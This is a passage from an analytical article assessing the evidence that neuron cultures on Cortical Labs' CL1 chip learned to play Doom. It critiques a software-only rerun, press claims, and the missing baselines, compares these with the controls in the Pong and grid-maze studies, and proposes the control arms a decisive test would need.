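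Even if the agent did clearly better with real spikes than with random ones, this would not show that the neurons had learned. Suppose that stimulating one group of electrodes always makes the nearby neurons fire, and that the neurons never change. The encoder could still learn the game and send its decisions through the culture, as if through a noisy cable. Replacing the real spikes with random ones would then stop the agent from learning, because the encoder's decisions would no longer get through.

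Cole replies that neurons are not static, and that the reward still improved when the encoder's weights were frozen. Freezing the encoder is a useful test, but the default settings leave the decoder trainable. Unless Cole froze the decoder too, it could have produced the improvement by learning to read fixed responses better.

### A rerun without neurons

Buntz (2026) reran Cole's code without living neurons for an article in the trade publication R&D World, *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*. The main experiment had 451 episodes across 15 seeds, with ten episodes per seed in each mode, or about 150 per mode. A further 150 runs on a laptop showed the same pattern.

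The lowest possible score was −1,000, and Buntz counted any episode above −600 as a breakthrough.

| Signal to the decoder | Episodes above −600 | Best episode |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 27% | −100 |
| Random | 7% | −330 |
| Zero | 8% | −380 |

The agent never killed an enemy in any mode, so higher scores reflected longer survival. Buntz concludes that the structured signal matters and that the decoder is not ignoring its input. He acknowledges, however, that a software-only run cannot show whether living neurons learn.

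The first conclusion depends on what the intact signal was, and the article does not identify it. Cole's code can run on Cortical Labs' simulator instead of a CL1. According to the simulator's documentation, Cortical Labs' *CL SDK*, the simulator replays a recording if the user supplies one. Otherwise it creates a temporary recording of random spikes, 60 seconds long by default, and replays that. Cole's notes also describe the simulator's spikes as random.

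Both kinds of recording exist before the game starts, so neither can respond to stimulation. More recent documentation from Cortical Labs describes how users can write their own source of spikes that does respond, but Buntz doesn't mention one. The intact signal was therefore almost certainly noise, unrelated to anything on the screen. This means that the encoder's output had no effect on the spikes, and no agent in any of the three modes received information from the screen.

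So the rerun compared a constant and two quite different kinds of noise. The simulator's default threshold marks 0.005% of samples as spikes, which is about 1.25 spikes per second on each electrode. At ten readings a second, a group of three electrodes would average about 0.4 spikes per reading and show none in roughly two thirds of readings. The random mode almost never gives a zero. A decoder that receives mostly zeros with occasional spikes will act differently from one that receives a steady stream of fractions, and one of them may happen to keep the player alive longer.

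The "intact" and "random" conditions differed by 20 percentage points with no neurons present, so a similar gap on a real CL1 would not be evidence that the neurons had helped.

The gap may also be partly luck. The independent units are the 15 seeds, and Buntz notes that some improved quickly while others stayed flat for all ten episodes. If all the episodes were independent, the gap's 95% interval would run from about 12 to 28 points. At the other extreme, where each seed either always passes −600 or never does, 27% and 7% amount to four passing seeds against one. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time if the modes were equally good. The actual uncertainty lies between these extremes, and a pass rate for each seed in each mode would show where.

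Ten episodes is also very little training. The software updates its networks once every 2,048 steps by default. If Buntz kept that setting, the episodes had to average more than 204 steps each for even one update to happen. None of the modes can have been near convergence, and some scores may come from networks that had barely changed from their random initial weights.

### The claim that the hybrid beat the algorithm

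Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reported that the neurons and the learning algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone, and presented this as a sign that the cells contributed to the learning. The article does not describe the baseline, its training time or the number of runs.

"The algorithm on its own" could refer to several baselines. If it means the zero mode, the baseline was designed so that it could not learn, and almost anything would beat it. With random spikes, the baseline could learn only fixed tendencies. The informative baseline would connect the encoder directly to the decoder, so that the software could respond to the game. Cole's notes mention the zero and random modes but not an agent with this direct connection. If Cole did train one, how much training it received would also matter.

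According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A clump of human brain cells on a computer chip*, the neurons played better than a player that fires at random. That is a low bar for a system containing two trained networks. Daily AI News' *Human brain cells on a chip learned to play Doom* reported a claim by Brett Kagan, Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer, that the chip learned much faster than conventional machine learning systems. Testing that claim would require learning curves for both.

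Kagan was more cautious in the interview *Meet the neuroscientist teaching neurons in a dish to play video games* (2026), saying that the Doom project "wasn't a rigorous scientific experiment" and that its purpose was to see what newcomers could build with the company's tools. The published evidence supports that description.

### Controls in Pong and in a simpler maze

Cortical Labs' earlier work had stronger controls. In a 2022 study in the journal *Neuron*, Kagan and colleagues had cultures of mouse or human neurons play Pong, a game where a paddle has to meet a moving ball. Eight stimulation sites signalled the ball's position relative to the paddle, and activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle. The neurons received predictable stimulation after a hit and random noise after a miss.

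The study compared these cultures with chips that held the nutrient liquid but no cells, with a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle, and with cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. Rallies grew longer over a session only for the cultures that played the full game. The chips without cells test whether the electronics or the scoring could produce the improvement, and the uninformed cultures test whether ordinary neural activity could produce it.

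These controls were convincing partly because the software could not learn. Kagan says in the interview that the team first fitted the inputs and outputs to each culture by hand, then decided to use one fixed layout and let the cells adapt to it. The Doom system added a trained encoder and decoder, so its software does learn.

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, had neuron cultures on CL1 units steer an agent towards food on a 6 × 6 grid. One fixed rule turned the direction of the food's smell into a pulse frequency, and another chose whichever of three actions matched the most active region of the culture. The researchers tried about 1,300 stimulation settings on 26 cultures.

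With the best 1% of settings, the share of correct actions rose from 39% in the first episode to 53% in the fifth, where chance is 33%. The researchers ran several controls:

- **No cells:** with only the liquid on the chip, the share stayed between 7% and 10%.
- **Swapped actions:** when they reread the best recordings with the regions assigned to the wrong actions, the share went from 32% to 29% on average.
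- **Replayed spikes:** the cultures earned 3.6 to 5.6 times as much reward as replayed spontaneous activity did.

The chip without cells is a weaker control than it looks, because a score so far below chance suggests that it produced few spikes and kept defaulting to the same action. That would make it similar to Cole's zero mode. The replayed activity is the better control because its firing is realistic.

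Selection also exaggerates the result, because the researchers picked the best settings by their scores and then reported learning in the same trials. For the best 10% of settings, the rise was about half as large, from 35% to 42%. However, they also report that settings chosen on some cultures produced learning in others, which is harder to explain by luck.

Zhou and colleagues also trained DQN for the same number of steps, and the cultures earned 18% to 25% more reward than it did. They then kept training DQN for up to 1,000 episodes instead of five, which nobody has reported doing for Doom. DQN levelled off at about 75% of the maximum reward and needed at least four times as many episodes as the cultures to match their score. This is evidence that the cultures learned faster than this version of DQN. However, this version was restricted to using each experience once, whereas DQN normally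 stores its experiences and learns from them repeatedly.

### What a decisive test would need

A test of the Doom system could use most of these controls. It would compare the full system, in which the neurons are live and both networks are being trained, with the following arms.

| Arm | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Spikes replayed from another Doom session, throughout training | Whether the current responses of the neurons matter, or only realistic activity |
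| Chip with liquid but no cells | Whether stimulation leaks into the recording and passes for spikes |
| Simulated relay that responds to stimulation but never changes | Whether the neurons learn, or only pass on what the encoder has learned |
| Live neurons, with encoder and decoder both frozen | Whether the neurons can improve the agent without any learning in software |
| The same, with feedback replayed from another session | Whether that improvement depends on feedback about the agent's own actions |
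| Encoder connected directly to decoder, tuned and trained to convergence | Whether software alone can do as well |

The relay is the least familiar arm and perhaps the most important. An experimenter cannot stop living neurons from changing, but can fit a model to recordings of how a culture responds to stimulation and hold that model fixed. Cortical Labs' simulator now accepts such models. If an agent trained with the relay did as well as one trained with live neurons, the culture would only be passing signals along.

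After training, the experimenter should also run the randomisation test on the finished agent, with replayed spikes in place of live ones.

Cultures vary, as random seeds do, so each live arm needs several of each. Reusing a culture in two arms saves cells but risks carrying over the effects of earlier stimulation, which Zhou and colleagues could not rule out in their experiment. Randomising the order of the arms would help, but using fresh cultures for each arm would be safer.

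The arms with living neurons are slow because the neurons play in real time. At ten steps a second, the 2,048 steps before each update take nearly three and a half minutes, so 1,000 updates would take about 57 hours. The software-only agent doesn't have this limit and can run on many machines at once. It is the easiest arm to train to convergence and the one most clearly missing from the published evidence on Doom.
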